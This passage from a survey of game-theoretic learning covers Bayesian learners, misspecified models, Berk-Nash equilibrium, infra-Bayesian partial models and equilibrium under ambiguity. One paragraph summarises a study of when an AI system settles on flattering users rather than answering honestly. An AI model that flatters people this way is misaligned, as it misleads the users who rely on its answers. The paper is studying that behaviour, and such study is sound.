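Kang (2026) applies the Bayesian position to language models in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. These models often fail to play equilibria in repeated games, and their choices look more like random draws from a belief than exact optimisation. Kang therefore models an agent that samples one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from its current beliefs and best-responds to it. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 1 − Σp² relative to an exact best response, where the p are the hypotheses' probabilities. With two hypotheses, the bound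 is 0.5 at even odds and about 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01.

Kang's claim is that such agents eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, without special training. It depends on several assumptions:

- The game is not of the type for which Norman's more permissive result fails. Matching pennies is of that type, while the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are not.
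- The actual course of play has a grain of truth in each agent's beliefs.
- Each agent chooses among a finite menu of hypotheses that includes the opponent's real strategy, and its beliefs converge on that strategy or on others that would call for the same plan.

The last assumption is the most demanding. A menu with both grim trigger and unconditional cooperation violates it, because the two are indistinguishable under mutual cooperation, yet grim trigger punishes defection and unconditional cooperation rewards it.

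Kang tests the idea on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, which plays against copies of itself in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a marketing game. One version of the agent uses the model directly. Another predicts the opponent's next action and responds only to that. The third has the model pick the opponent's strategy from a menu, then simulates several candidate strategies against it and keeps the best. In theory, agents that look one round ahead should settle on an equilibrium of the stage game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Only the third version should be able to sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards. Kang reports that the simulations confirm both predictions.

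The menus contain only deterministic strategies, chosen so that play refutes each wrong entry. The experiment's design therefore solves the grain-of-truth problem for the agents, much as the trigger strategies did for Kalai and Lehrer's players. The experiment is evidence that the procedure works when the menu is right, but weak evidence about independently built agents that have not been given lists of each other's strategies.

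### Players who predict their own actions

All the players so far treat their own choice as independent of the others' simultaneous choices. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their "embedded" agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. An ordinary, "decoupled" agent revises its beliefs only when it observes something, while an embedded agent also treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in.

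Suppose two similar programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each assigns probability 0.45 to both cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting, and 0.05 to each of the mixed outcomes. A decoupled agent believes the other cooperates with probability 0.5 regardless of its own choice, so it expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. An embedded agent conditions on its own choice. It believes the other cooperates with probability 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.1 if it defects, so it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting, and it cooperates. In general, if p is the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent does, and q the probability given that the agent defects, cooperating is better when p − q is greater than ½. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Its critics object that the agent's choice does not cause the other player to do anything, and a causal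 decision theorist would defect even against an exact copy.

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, these beliefs also reflect the real similarities between the players. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria, and under additional conditions to embedded equilibria. They extend reflective oracles to this setting to supply the grain of truth, and prove the existence of a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Its prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Similar agents make a universe shorter to describe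 because their common part is described only once, so these agents expect some similarity from the start.

This makes cooperation possible between players who would otherwise defect, but does not ensure it. If two embedded agents cooperate in every round, they learn that p is close to 1, but q stays at its prior value. If they look only at the current round, they continue to cooperate as long as q is below ½. If they defect in every round, they learn that q is close to 0 but never test p, and they continue to defect as long as p is below ½.

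### Whose oracle, and which equilibrium

There are many different reflective oracles. An oracle can assign any output to a program that never halts, and Wyeth and colleagues show that every strategy is computable with some reflective oracle. The choice of oracle matters little to a single player whose opponents are ordinary programs, because every oracle's class includes all computable strategies. But the class was built for games between players of equal power, where the choice does matter because a strategy that relies on one oracle may be missing from a class built on another.

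In the stag hunt, the choice of oracle can determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other hunts stag with probability greater than ½, and hunts stag if the answer is yes. Three sets of answers are consistent: always yes to both players, always no to both, or a fair coin toss for each. These correspond to the game's three equilibria, which yield 2, 1 and 1 per player, respectively. If player 1's oracle always answers yes and player 2's always answers no, player 1 hunts stag alone and gets 0. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

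Even with a shared oracle, the prior can lock players into a bad equilibrium. The convergence theorem allows any prior that gives positive weight to every strategy in the class, as long as a program can approximate the weights from below. For example, two players in the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9 might each give probability 0.96 to an opponent who always defects and spread the other 0.04 over the whole class. A player who tries cooperation for one round loses 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.096 on average and can gain at most 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, because a defector is sure of at least 1 and nobody can get more than 3. Both therefore defect from the start, and each round of defection makes them more confident that the other always defects. They predict each other perfectly and earn 1 per round forever, even though the class contains grim trigger and every other computable way of cooperating.

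## Second position: accept wrong models and study where learning settles

The players of the previous section avoid wrong models only with the help of an idealised oracle. Many economists accept wrong models instead. People misjudge their ability and overlook causes, and sometimes simplify on purpose because the true environment is too complex to represent, as Esponda and Pouzo (2026) note in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*. These economists write down a player's wrong model, let the player learn within it by Bayes' rule, and ask where the learning can settle. They trace the question to Frank Hahn, who in 1973 described equilibrium as a state in which new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory.

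A wrong model does not always lead to a wrong decision. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) compares two people who choose how hard to work under a progressive income tax. Both misunderstand the tax schedule, but the best choice depends on the marginal rate at the income they earn. One believes that the marginal rate is the same at every income. Under the paper's assumptions about random income shocks, this person learns the correct marginal rate around their actual income from their own tax bills, and so works the optimal amount. The other believes that tax is a fixed share of income, mistakes the average rate for the marginal one, and works too much.

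### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

The mildest kind of error is a false belief about situations that never arise in play. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a state in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play but may be false elsewhere.

Suppose that in the stag hunt player 1 moves first and player 2 sees the move. Player 2 gets 2 from joining a stag hunt and 1 from hunting rabbit, so it would always join. But player 1 thinks there is only a 5% chance that player 2 is the kind of player who joins. It expects 0.1 from hunting stag, so it hunts rabbit. Player 2 sees this and hunts rabbit too. Both get 1 in every round, and nothing ever contradicts player 1's belief. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would get 2 by hunting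 stag.

Patience makes such errors rarer. Suppose player 1 has discount factor 0.9 and gives probability p to a partner who always joins and 1 − p to one who never does. Trying the stag once, and switching to rabbits if it fails, is worth 2p + 0.9(1 − p). This exceeds 1, the value of always hunting rabbits, when p is above 1/11. If p is 5%, player 1 still never tries the stag and so keeps the false belief.

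Players can fail to learn the truth in this way even when it is among their hypotheses. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2021) studies players who share a belief about an unknown feature of their payoffs, update it by Bayes' rule, and keep adjusting their strategies to each other. The shared belief gives the truth positive weight from the start. Beliefs and strategies converge with probability 1 in games, including zero-sum games, where the adjustments would converge if everyone knew the payoffs. But the final belief can still give weight to false hypotheses that predict the correct payoffs for the final strategies but not for all others. Play is certain to end in the same state wherever it starts only if every state where it could settle would reveal the truth.

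### The best-fitting wrong model

If the truth is not among a player's hypotheses, the player can also be wrong about what it sees every day. Robert Berk worked out in 1966 how Bayesian beliefs behave in the long run in this case. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate his result with an observer of a fair coin who considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The observer ends up certain of 0.6. If it starts out considering all four equally likely, 50 heads in 100 flips make 0.6 about 800 times as likely as 0.3, the next most likely. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so the observer never notices that all of them fit badly. After 10,000 flips with 5,000 heads, it is practically certain of 0.6, even though that result is about 20 standard deviations from the mean under 0.6.

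A player in a game affects its own data, so what fits best depends on what it does. Berk–Nash equilibrium handles this by determining beliefs and actions together. Without private signals, Esponda and Pouzo's definition has four parts:

- The model class is a set of parameters θ. Each gives a probability Q_θ(y | x) for every observation y that the player might make after taking action x. The true probabilities Q_σ(y | x) depend on the strategies σ that all the players use.
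- The divergence K measures how badly a parameter fits:

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · E[ ln( Q_σ(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ) ], summed over the player's own actions x

- The best-fitting parameters are those with the lowest K, given the strategies in use.
- The player's strategy is optimal if each action it uses has the highest expected payoff under the player's belief.

Here σ(x) is the probability that the player takes action x, and E is the average over the true distribution of outcomes. Strategies form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to that player's best-fitting parameters. An action that the player never takes has weight zero in K, so errors about that action don't affect how well a parameter fits.

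Older equilibrium concepts are special cases of Berk–Nash equilibrium. If each player's class contains the true probabilities, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If, in addition, each player's best-fitting parameters all imply the same probabilities for every action, including actions the player doesn't take, it is a Nash equilibrium.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game with finitely many actions and observations has such an equilibrium, as long as the class contains no isolated parameter that rules out something that can happen. They also give an example that violates this condition and has no equilibrium. A player chooses between actions A and B, which succeed with probability ¼ and ¾. It considers only two possibilities: either A never succeeds and B succeeds ¾ of the time, or both succeed ¼ of the time. The payoffs, which need not reward success, make it prefer A in the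 first case and B in the second. If it always plays B, the first possibility fits better, so it should switch to A. If it ever plays A, a single success refutes the first possibility, so it should play B. Every strategy therefore produces data that favor a different one.

### A player who faces tit-for-tat

Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma faces tit-for-tat but believes that its opponent cooperates with some fixed probability q, regardless of what the player does. Defecting then seems to yield 1 + 2q and cooperating 2q, so defecting looks better for every q and the player defects from the start. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and defects in every later one. If the player starts out considering all values of q equally likely, its estimate of q is ⅔ after one round, 1/6 after ten and about 0.02 after a hundred. The estimate approaches 0, and the player gets 1 per round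 after the first, although it could have had 2 by always cooperating.

This player defects even when it is very patient, with a discount factor of 0.999, because it believes that its present move has no effect on the future.

Its final belief fits everything it sees, since the parameter q = 0 has a divergence of zero when it always defects. It is wrong only about what would happen after it cooperated. The rabbit hunter above made a similar mistake but could correct it with one experiment, while this player would misread any number of them. Suppose it cooperated at random in a fraction p of the rounds. Tit-for-tat would copy each move one round later, so it would also cooperate in a fraction p of the rounds, and the player would find no connection between its own move and the other's move in the same round. It would average 1 + 2p when it defected and 2p when it cooperated, just as its model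 predicts. Yet its overall average would be 1 + p, which rises with p. Each cooperative move lowers its payoff by 1 in the current round and raises it by 2 in the next, but the model leaves out the second effect.

Strictly, the example lies outside Esponda and Pouzo's framework, which assumes that players see their environment as stationary and don't try to influence each other's later play. It fits exactly if the opponent moves second in each round and copies the player's move. If the player cooperates in a fraction p of the rounds, the divergence is p ln(1/q) + (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)), which is lowest at q = p. Defecting is optimal for every q, so the only Berk–Nash equilibrium is to always defect and believe q = 0. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020) use the term "causation neglect" for the player's error of treating outcomes as independent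 of its actions.

In this version, experiments do produce evidence against the model, because the other player cooperates exactly when the player does. At p = 0.1, the best fit still has a divergence of about 0.33 per round, while a model with a separate probability for each action would reach zero. A Bayesian who considers only fixed values of q cannot use this evidence, because it counts against all of them.

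Esponda and Pouzo leave influence out of the framework because a player who models how others learn must also model what they believe about the player's own learning, and so on without end. Berk–Nash equilibrium, like Nash equilibrium, avoids this regress by letting each player respond only to how the others actually play. That is reasonable in a large population where people rarely meet twice, but in a long game between two players, influence is the main reason to cooperate.

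It is also unclear why players would keep a model that lowers their payoffs so much. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) points out that most of this literature takes the wrong model as given. It instead studies when players with wrong models would survive in competition with others, judged by the payoffs they actually get. Tit-for-tat players earn 2 with each other, so in a population made up mostly of them, the fixed-q player would earn much less.

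### When play settles and when it cycles

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players' strategies settle, they settle on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The result assumes that small random shocks affect payoffs and, in its basic form, that players care only about the current round. It does not guarantee that play settles. Conversely, Esponda and Pouzo show that play can settle on a given equilibrium from suitable starting beliefs if the best-fitting parameters make the same predictions for the actions in use and players are allowed to make mistakes that shrink over time.

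Beliefs can fail to settle even when the player has no influence on the data. For example, an observer of a fair coin might consider only two chances of heads, ¼ and ¾, which fit equally well. Each head multiplies the odds of ¾ against ¼ by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on how far heads is ahead of tails. A lead of ten for either side, which is ordinary after a hundred flips, makes one hypothesis about 59,000 times as likely as the other. But heads and tails each take the lead infinitely often, so the observer keeps swinging from near certainty in one hypothesis to near certainty in the other.

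Now let the observer bet on each flip at even odds. Always betting on heads is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, supported by the belief that the chance of heads is ¾, and always betting on tails is another. Neither can last, because the observer will eventually become convinced that the other side is more likely. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if a single learner's action settles, that action must be optimal under every belief over the best-fitting hypotheses, however patient the learner is. They call such an action a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium. If the action is also strictly better than every alternative under all these beliefs, suitable starting beliefs can make the probability that play converges to it as close to 1 as one likes. If the learner thinks its actions don't affect outcomes, play has a positive chance of settling on each such equilibrium from any starting beliefs that rule out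 none of the learner's hypotheses. Defecting against the copying opponent is an extreme case, because it is strictly better under every belief in the class and play settles at once.

Sometimes an agent with a wrong model cannot settle on any single action. Esponda and Pouzo use an example based on Yaw Nyarko's 1991 work. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. It believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, from between 33 and 40 units at a price of zero, by 3 to 3.5 units for each unit of price. The true figures are 42 and 4, outside both ranges. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price and revenue of 100, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, the lines that fit predict revenue of 54 to 60 at the low price, so it lowers the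 price again. The only equilibrium is mixed: the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36 and believes that both prices bring in about 66.7. Its price never settles, but it loses little in this equilibrium, because its average revenue is also about 66.7, compared with 68 from always charging 2.

When actions keep changing, their long-run frequencies may still converge. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) tracks these frequencies with a continuous-time system that moves them towards actions that are optimal under the beliefs that best fit the frequencies so far. If one state attracts the system from every starting point, the frequencies converge to it with probability 1. At such a state, different actions may be optimal under different beliefs. For a player who looks only at the current round, the state is an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium if the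 best-fitting parameters all make the same predictions about the actions being played.

In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (2023), Frick, Iijima and Ishii rank hypotheses by how accurately they predict, and derive conditions under which beliefs converge from nearby starting points or from any starting point. They also find that when information comes in slowly, as when people learn one after another from their predecessors' choices, a vanishingly small error in the model can cause an extreme failure of learning, even if people with the correct model would find the truth.

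Games can have the same fragility. Esponda and Pouzo report a result by Murooka and Yamamoto about two players who see a shared outcome but not each other's actions. Each infers the other's action by assuming that the other shares its beliefs. Under some technical conditions, if they are even slightly wrong about one feature of the game, their beliefs about another feature have no chance of staying near the truth.

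Research since 2025 has mostly asked which of several equilibria learners reach:

- *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) studies a society that is certain of a wrong value for one feature of its economy while it learns about another. Its beliefs converge with probability 1 to those of a locally stable Berk–Nash equilibrium, and each such equilibrium has a positive chance.
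- *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) applies Thompson sampling to a choice between two actions with two wrong models. In one case play ends in either of two equilibria, with probabilities that the paper derives. The random draws that helped players with correct models to explore here decide which error they end up with.
- *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) considers a continuum of hypotheses. It shows that any action on which learning settles must be optimal for a belief confined to a particular subset of the best-fitting ones, which rules out further equilibria.

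*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems that can answer honestly or flatter the user. The reward structure fixes a number for each kind of answer. If the system's model of its situation is correct, only one kind of answer is stable unless the two numbers are equal. Under the wrong model, an answer is an equilibrium when its number is above ½. If both numbers are above ½, the system can settle on either answer. If both are below ½, neither is stable and the best response alternates between them.

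### Leaving the question open

None of the players so far suspects that its model is wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that in Berk–Nash equilibrium only the outside analyst considers this possibility, while the players are indifferent both to it and to ambiguity. The paper studies players who do guard against having a wrong model. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem earlier, when the agent forms its hypotheses.

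The fixed-q player and an infra-Bayesian agent can both have a very crude picture of tit-for-tat. But the fixed-q model implies that tit-for-tat responds to cooperation the same way it responds to defection, which is false. A partial model can leave some of these cases open. For example, the hypothesis "if I cooperate, the other cooperates in the next round" allows any move in the first round and after I defect, so tit-for-tat satisfies it.

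An agent that acts on this hypothesis assumes the worst wherever the hypothesis allows anything. If it always defects, it is sure of only 1 per round. If it always cooperates, its worst case is 0 in the first round and 2 in each later one, a discounted average of 2γ. It could also alternate between cooperating and defecting, to exploit each promised cooperation. Its worst case is then 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, a discounted average of 3γ/(1 + γ). When γ is above ½, always cooperating has the best worst case of the three, so the agent always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, it then gets 2 in every round.

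| Belief about the other player | True of tit-for-tat | Play against tit-for-tat | Long-run payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperates with a fixed probability | No | Defect | 1 |
| May do anything | Yes | Defect | 1 |
| Never defects first | Yes | Cooperate | 2 |
| Returns cooperation in the next round | Yes | Cooperate | 2 |

The table assumes that γ is above ½ and that the agent acts on the belief from the first round. Its second row shows that a partial model must be informative as well as true. The model must also be informative about the situation the agent is in. Suppose the agent has already defected for a hundred rounds. "Never defects first" now allows the other player to defect forever, so the agent has no reason to stop defecting. "Returns cooperation" still guarantees 2 per round after one bad round, so cooperating is worth 1.8 at γ = 0.9.

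A Bayesian could also escape this example by using two probabilities, one for the other's cooperation after its own cooperation and one for after its own defection. This class contains tit-for-tat, and a patient player who explores both moves would learn to cooperate. The partial model's advantage is that it also covers opponents outside this class. The two-probability player believes that it can always repair the damage from a single defection, so it is willing to test whether defection goes unpunished. If γ = 0.9 and it already knows that the other returns cooperation, a chance of about 8% that the other never punishes is enough to make the test worthwhile. The test loses little payoff against tit-for-tat, but it permanently ends cooperation with grim trigger, which lies outside the class. An agent that relies on "never defects first" runs no such risk, because that hypothesis covers grim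 trigger too.

The advantage also depends on the prior, as it does for a Bayesian. An agent that gives the hypothesis "never defects first" too little weight relative to "anything may happen" defects from the start, and tit-for-tat then defects too. Both hypotheses allow this, so the agent learns nothing that could change its mind. It ends up with a payoff of 1 per round, like the rabbit hunter, even though all its hypotheses are true. Infra-Bayesianism does not by itself determine which partial models an agent should start with.

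Tit-for-tat is also an easy opponent because its strategy is fixed, so the hypothesis about it is true whatever the agent believes. Another learner's strategy depends on its own hypotheses. If two patient agents both act on the hypothesis that the other returns cooperation, both always cooperate, which makes both hypotheses true. If both instead act on the hypothesis that anything may happen, both always defect, and neither observes anything that gives it a reason to change.

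## Third position: equilibrium between players who assign no single probability to each other

Suppose a stag hunter believes that the partner will hunt stag with probability 0.55. Hunting stag then yields 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 on average, more than the rabbit's 1, so the hunter goes for the stag. A second hunter believes only that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If this hunter judges each action by its worst case, hunting stag is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the hunter takes the rabbit. Randomising doesn't help, because hunting stag with probability m guarantees only 1 − 0.2m on average.

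Like the first hunter, the players in the previous two positions all end up with a probability for every move, whether they are right or wrong about each other. Since the early 1990s, game theorists have also studied equilibrium between players like the second hunter.

### What caution changes in a single game

The case for taking the cautious hunter seriously began with an example of Daniel Ellsberg's, which Klibanoff (1996) recalls in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on black than on red, and would also rather win it on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". The first preference implies that red is less likely than black and the second implies that it is more likely, so no single probability fits both. A credal set fits both if people judge each bet by its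 worst case. If the chance of red can be anything from 0 to ⅔, the lowest expected winnings are about $33 for black and $0 for red, and about $67 for "red or yellow" and $33 for "black or yellow".

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that a short list of axioms leads to the worst-case rule that infra-Bayesian agents apply within each hypothesis. Some evidence suggests that people also reason this way about opponents. Klibanoff cites four game experiments by Camerer and Karjalainen in which 40 to 65% of subjects showed some aversion to ambiguity, though it was often modest.

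In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, caution changes nothing, because defecting is best under every belief. In the stag hunt, caution favours hunting rabbit. In matching pennies, it gives players a reason to randomise. If a player believes only that the chance of the other showing heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, showing heads and showing tails each have a worst-case expected payoff of −0.2, while tossing the coin guarantees an expected payoff of 0. A player with a single belief may be willing to toss the coin but never strictly prefers it. Klibanoff proves that in a game with two actions each, a player gains nothing by mixing if one move of the opponent is the worst for both of the player's actions. This applies to the stag hunt, because a partner who hunts rabbit ruins the stag hunt and leaves a rabbit hunter no better off.

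### Must beliefs contain the truth?

Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium Under Knightian Uncertainty*, describe beliefs by weights that need not add up to 1. The cautious hunter could put weight 0.4 on "stag" and 0.4 on "rabbit" and leave the other 0.2 unassigned. Only the assigned weight counts towards a gain, so the stag is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. This is also the worst-case expected payoff when the probability of "stag" can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Schmeidler proved that the two calculations always agree if, for any events E and F, the weights of "E or F" and "E and F" add up to at least as much as the weights of E and F.

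In Dow and Werlang's equilibrium, each player has a set of beliefs about the other's play and picks the pure strategy with the best worst-case expected payoff over that set. At least one distribution in the set must put all its weight on pure strategies that are optimal for the other player. Dow and Werlang prove that an equilibrium exists for any degree of uncertainty. They also show that backward induction, the argument that players who know which round is last must defect in every round, fails when the prisoner's dilemma is played twice.

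This can happen with the payoffs used here. Suppose each player considers two kinds of opponent possible, along with every mixture of them. One kind cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. The other defects in the first round and then cooperates only if the player has cooperated.

| Player's plan | Against the first kind | Against the other kind | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
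| Cooperate, then defect | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Defect twice | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

No other plan guarantees 3, so both players cooperate and then defect. Each is then the first kind of opponent, which the other considered possible. Each player earns 3 in total instead of the 2 it would get if both defected twice.

Cooperation depends on what the belief set contains. If the set also includes an opponent who always defects, the first plan guarantees only 1 and both players defect throughout. Cooperation also depends on the definition of equilibrium. The 1992 draft, *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*, had two definitions and reported the breakdown for one of them. Dow and Werlang relate their finding to an older explanation by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in which players cooperate because they give some probability to a specific kind of irrational opponent.

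Klibanoff's equilibrium has two conditions:

- Each player's strategy, which may be mixed, has the highest worst case over that player's belief set.
- Each belief set contains the strategies that the others really use.

If every belief set is a single point, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If every set contains all possible strategies, each player plays a maximin strategy. An equilibrium always exists because every Nash equilibrium qualifies.

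*Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (Lo 1995; journal version 1996) sets a stronger condition, that every strategy a player considers possible must be a best response for the other player. Players in effect know each other's beliefs and are unsure only which of several equally good responses the other will choose.

The difference shows in an example of Klibanoff's:

| | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
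| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 goes up** | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes down** | 0, 4 | 0, −100 |

Up is always better for player 1, so in the only Nash equilibrium player 2 goes right and gets 2. But going right is disastrous for player 2 if player 1 goes down. In Klibanoff's equilibrium, if some belief in the set gives "down" a probability of at least 1/53, player 2 goes left and gets 0. Lo's definition rules this out, because going down is never a best response. A similar refinement by Klibanoff allows only beliefs about strategies that survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

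The cautious hunter is not in equilibrium under any of the three definitions. This hunter is certain to take the rabbit, so in equilibrium the partner must consider that possible. The partner's worst case from hunting stag is then 0, so the partner takes the rabbit too. The probability that the partner hunts stag is therefore 0, outside the cautious hunter's range of 0.4 to 0.6. That range may be reasonable when strangers first meet, but not once their play has settled.

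Under Klibanoff's definition, two hunters can settle on rabbits if each considers any probability from 0 to 0.6 possible for the other hunting stag, and they can settle on stag if the range is 0.5 to 1. Partners can therefore keep hunting stag despite considerable doubts about each other, as long as no probability in the range falls below ½. The definition also allows outcomes that are not Nash equilibria. For example, if both hunt stag with probability 0.8 and the range is 0.5 to 0.8, the worst-case expected payoff from hunting stag is exactly 1, the same as from hunting rabbits, so neither has a reason to change.

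Klibanoff sees a flaw in the worst-case rule. Suppose a player gets 1 if both players go up and 0 otherwise. If the player considers everything possible, the worst case is 0 for both actions, so the rule ranks them equally, even though going up is never worse and sometimes better. Klibanoff fixes this by breaking ties with a second, smaller set of beliefs.

Two later papers generalise Dow and Werlang's equilibrium. *Ambiguous games* (Marinacci, 2000) adds to the description of the game a function that determines how much ambiguity affects the players' beliefs, and proves a general existence result. Dow and Werlang had assumed the same degree of uncertainty for all events. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey (2000) extend the approach to any number of players.

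### An opponent who may do anything

Jörn Rothe reduces the ambiguity to one number. With probability 1 − ε, the opponent is rational and plays its equilibrium strategy σ*. With probability ε, it is unpredictable, and the player prepares for the worst. The player chooses the strategy σ that maximises

(1 − ε) · u(σ, σ*) + ε · min over all σ′ of u(σ, σ′)

An infra-Bayesian agent would maximise the same sum in a single round if it gave weight 1 − ε to the hypothesis "the other player plays σ*" and weight ε to "anything may happen". But here the equilibrium specifies σ*, so the player does not have to learn it.

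Rothe proves that an equilibrium exists for every ε. In zero-sum games, these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. In other games, the equilibria depend on ε. In the stag hunt, hunting stag with a rational stag hunter is worth 2(1 − ε), so both players hunting stag is an equilibrium only if ε is at most ½. Both players hunting rabbit is an equilibrium for every ε.

Caution can also favour the better outcome. Suppose two players each choose one of two meeting places and get 2 each if they meet at the first, 1 each if they meet at the second, and 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at the first place is an equilibrium for ε up to ⅔, and meeting at the second only for ε up to ⅓. Neither place guarantees a positive payoff, so a cautious player has no reason to prefer the worse one, whereas in the stag hunt the worse outcome comes from an action that needs no partner. Similarly, Eichberger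 and Kelsey predict that more ambiguity should make everyone better off when one player's effort substitutes for another's, and worse off when efforts reinforce each other.

### Ambiguity on purpose and ambiguity about the game

In *Ellsberg Games*, by Frank Riedel and Linda Sass, a player can make its strategy ambiguous by tying its action to a draw from an urn whose composition nobody knows. Its strategy is then a set of distributions. The other players know the set and evaluate their own strategies by the worst case within it. Every Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing from ambiguity when everyone else uses exact probabilities.

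With three players, imprecise probabilities can support outcomes that no exact probabilities support. Suppose countries A and B get 4 each if they keep the peace. If either attacks, a great power punishes one of them, which gets 0 while the other gets 9. If the great power punishes A with a known probability p, A expects 9(1 − p) from war and B expects 9p. These add up to 9, so at least one country expects more than 4 and attacks. If the great power instead leaves p unspecified between 0.4 and 0.6, each country's worst-case expected payoff from war is 3.6, so both keep the peace. The great power never has to carry out its threat, so it has no reason to change its strategy.

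Other theorists assume that players know each other's strategies but face ambiguity about the game itself. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, study firms that know only bounds on demand or on a rival's costs. A player's loss under a given belief is how far its payoff falls short of the most it could have got. In their perfect compromise equilibrium, each player minimises its largest loss over all its beliefs, and may randomise to do so. Players update each prior separately by Bayes' rule, and the paper shows that an equilibrium exists in every finite game.

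Schlag and Zapechelnyuk do not apply their rule to doubts about other players, but the cautious hunter shows how it differs from worst-case reasoning. Hunting stag loses 0.2 if the probability is 0.4, and hunting rabbit loses 0.2 if it is 0.6. Tossing a coin between them loses at most 0.1, so the hunter would do that. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prefer their rule partly because maximising the worst payoff makes firms in price competition shut down when they are unsure of a rival's costs. Their rule also allows trade between people who know only bounds on an object's common value, which a theorem rules out for Bayesian players with a common prior.

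*Non-Cooperative Games with Uncertainty* (Konczer, 2025) combines regret with equilibrium in a similar way. In its example, one general chooses whether to defend a hill route or a valley, and another chooses which to attack. A storm would destroy an army attacking through the hills, but neither general can assign a probability to a storm. Each acts on the probability that maximises its own expected regret. The attacker treats a storm as 59% likely and the defender as 29% likely, although both know equally little about the weather.

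*Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity* (Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin, 2019) uses belief sets without a worst case or a compromise. It requires a rational strategy to be a best response to every belief in the set. One belief can assume that the opponent is rational while another gives every strategy some probability, which justifies repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies. A rational choice may not exist, however. The cautious hunter has none, since the stag is better at a probability of 0.6 and the rabbit at 0.4.

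| Concept | What is ambiguous | Do players randomise? | Does an equilibrium exist? | Compared with Nash equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dow and Werlang | The other player's strategy | No | Yes, for any degree of uncertainty | Adds cautious play and some cooperation in the twice-repeated prisoner's dilemma |
| Marinacci; Eichberger and Kelsey | The others' strategies | No | Yes | Similar to Dow and Werlang, with varying ambiguity or more players |
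| Klibanoff | The others' strategies, but the set contains the true ones | Yes, sometimes as a strict preference | Yes | Keeps all Nash equilibria and adds maximin play and cases in between |
| Lo | Which best response the others use | Yes | Yes | Adds outcomes only where a player has several best responses |
| Rothe | What an irrational opponent does | Yes | Yes, for every ε | Same in zero-sum games; elsewhere it can add outcomes and remove others as ε grows |
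| *Ellsberg Games* | An action that a player leaves ambiguous on purpose | Yes, also with unknown odds | Yes | Keeps all Nash equilibria and adds others, such as the peace above |
| Schlag and Zapechelnyuk | The state of the game | Yes | Yes, in finite games | Same as perfect Bayesian equilibrium with one prior; adds some trade |

### Where the ambiguity comes from and whether it lasts

Most of these concepts let the analyst choose the size of the belief set, and a suitable choice can support many outcomes. Klibanoff shows that an equilibrium is unique only if the game has a single Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays their only maximin strategy. He regards this flexibility as an advantage because the analyst can predict how behaviour changes as players become less certain. Experimenters could test such predictions by showing only some subjects a record of the opponent's past games.

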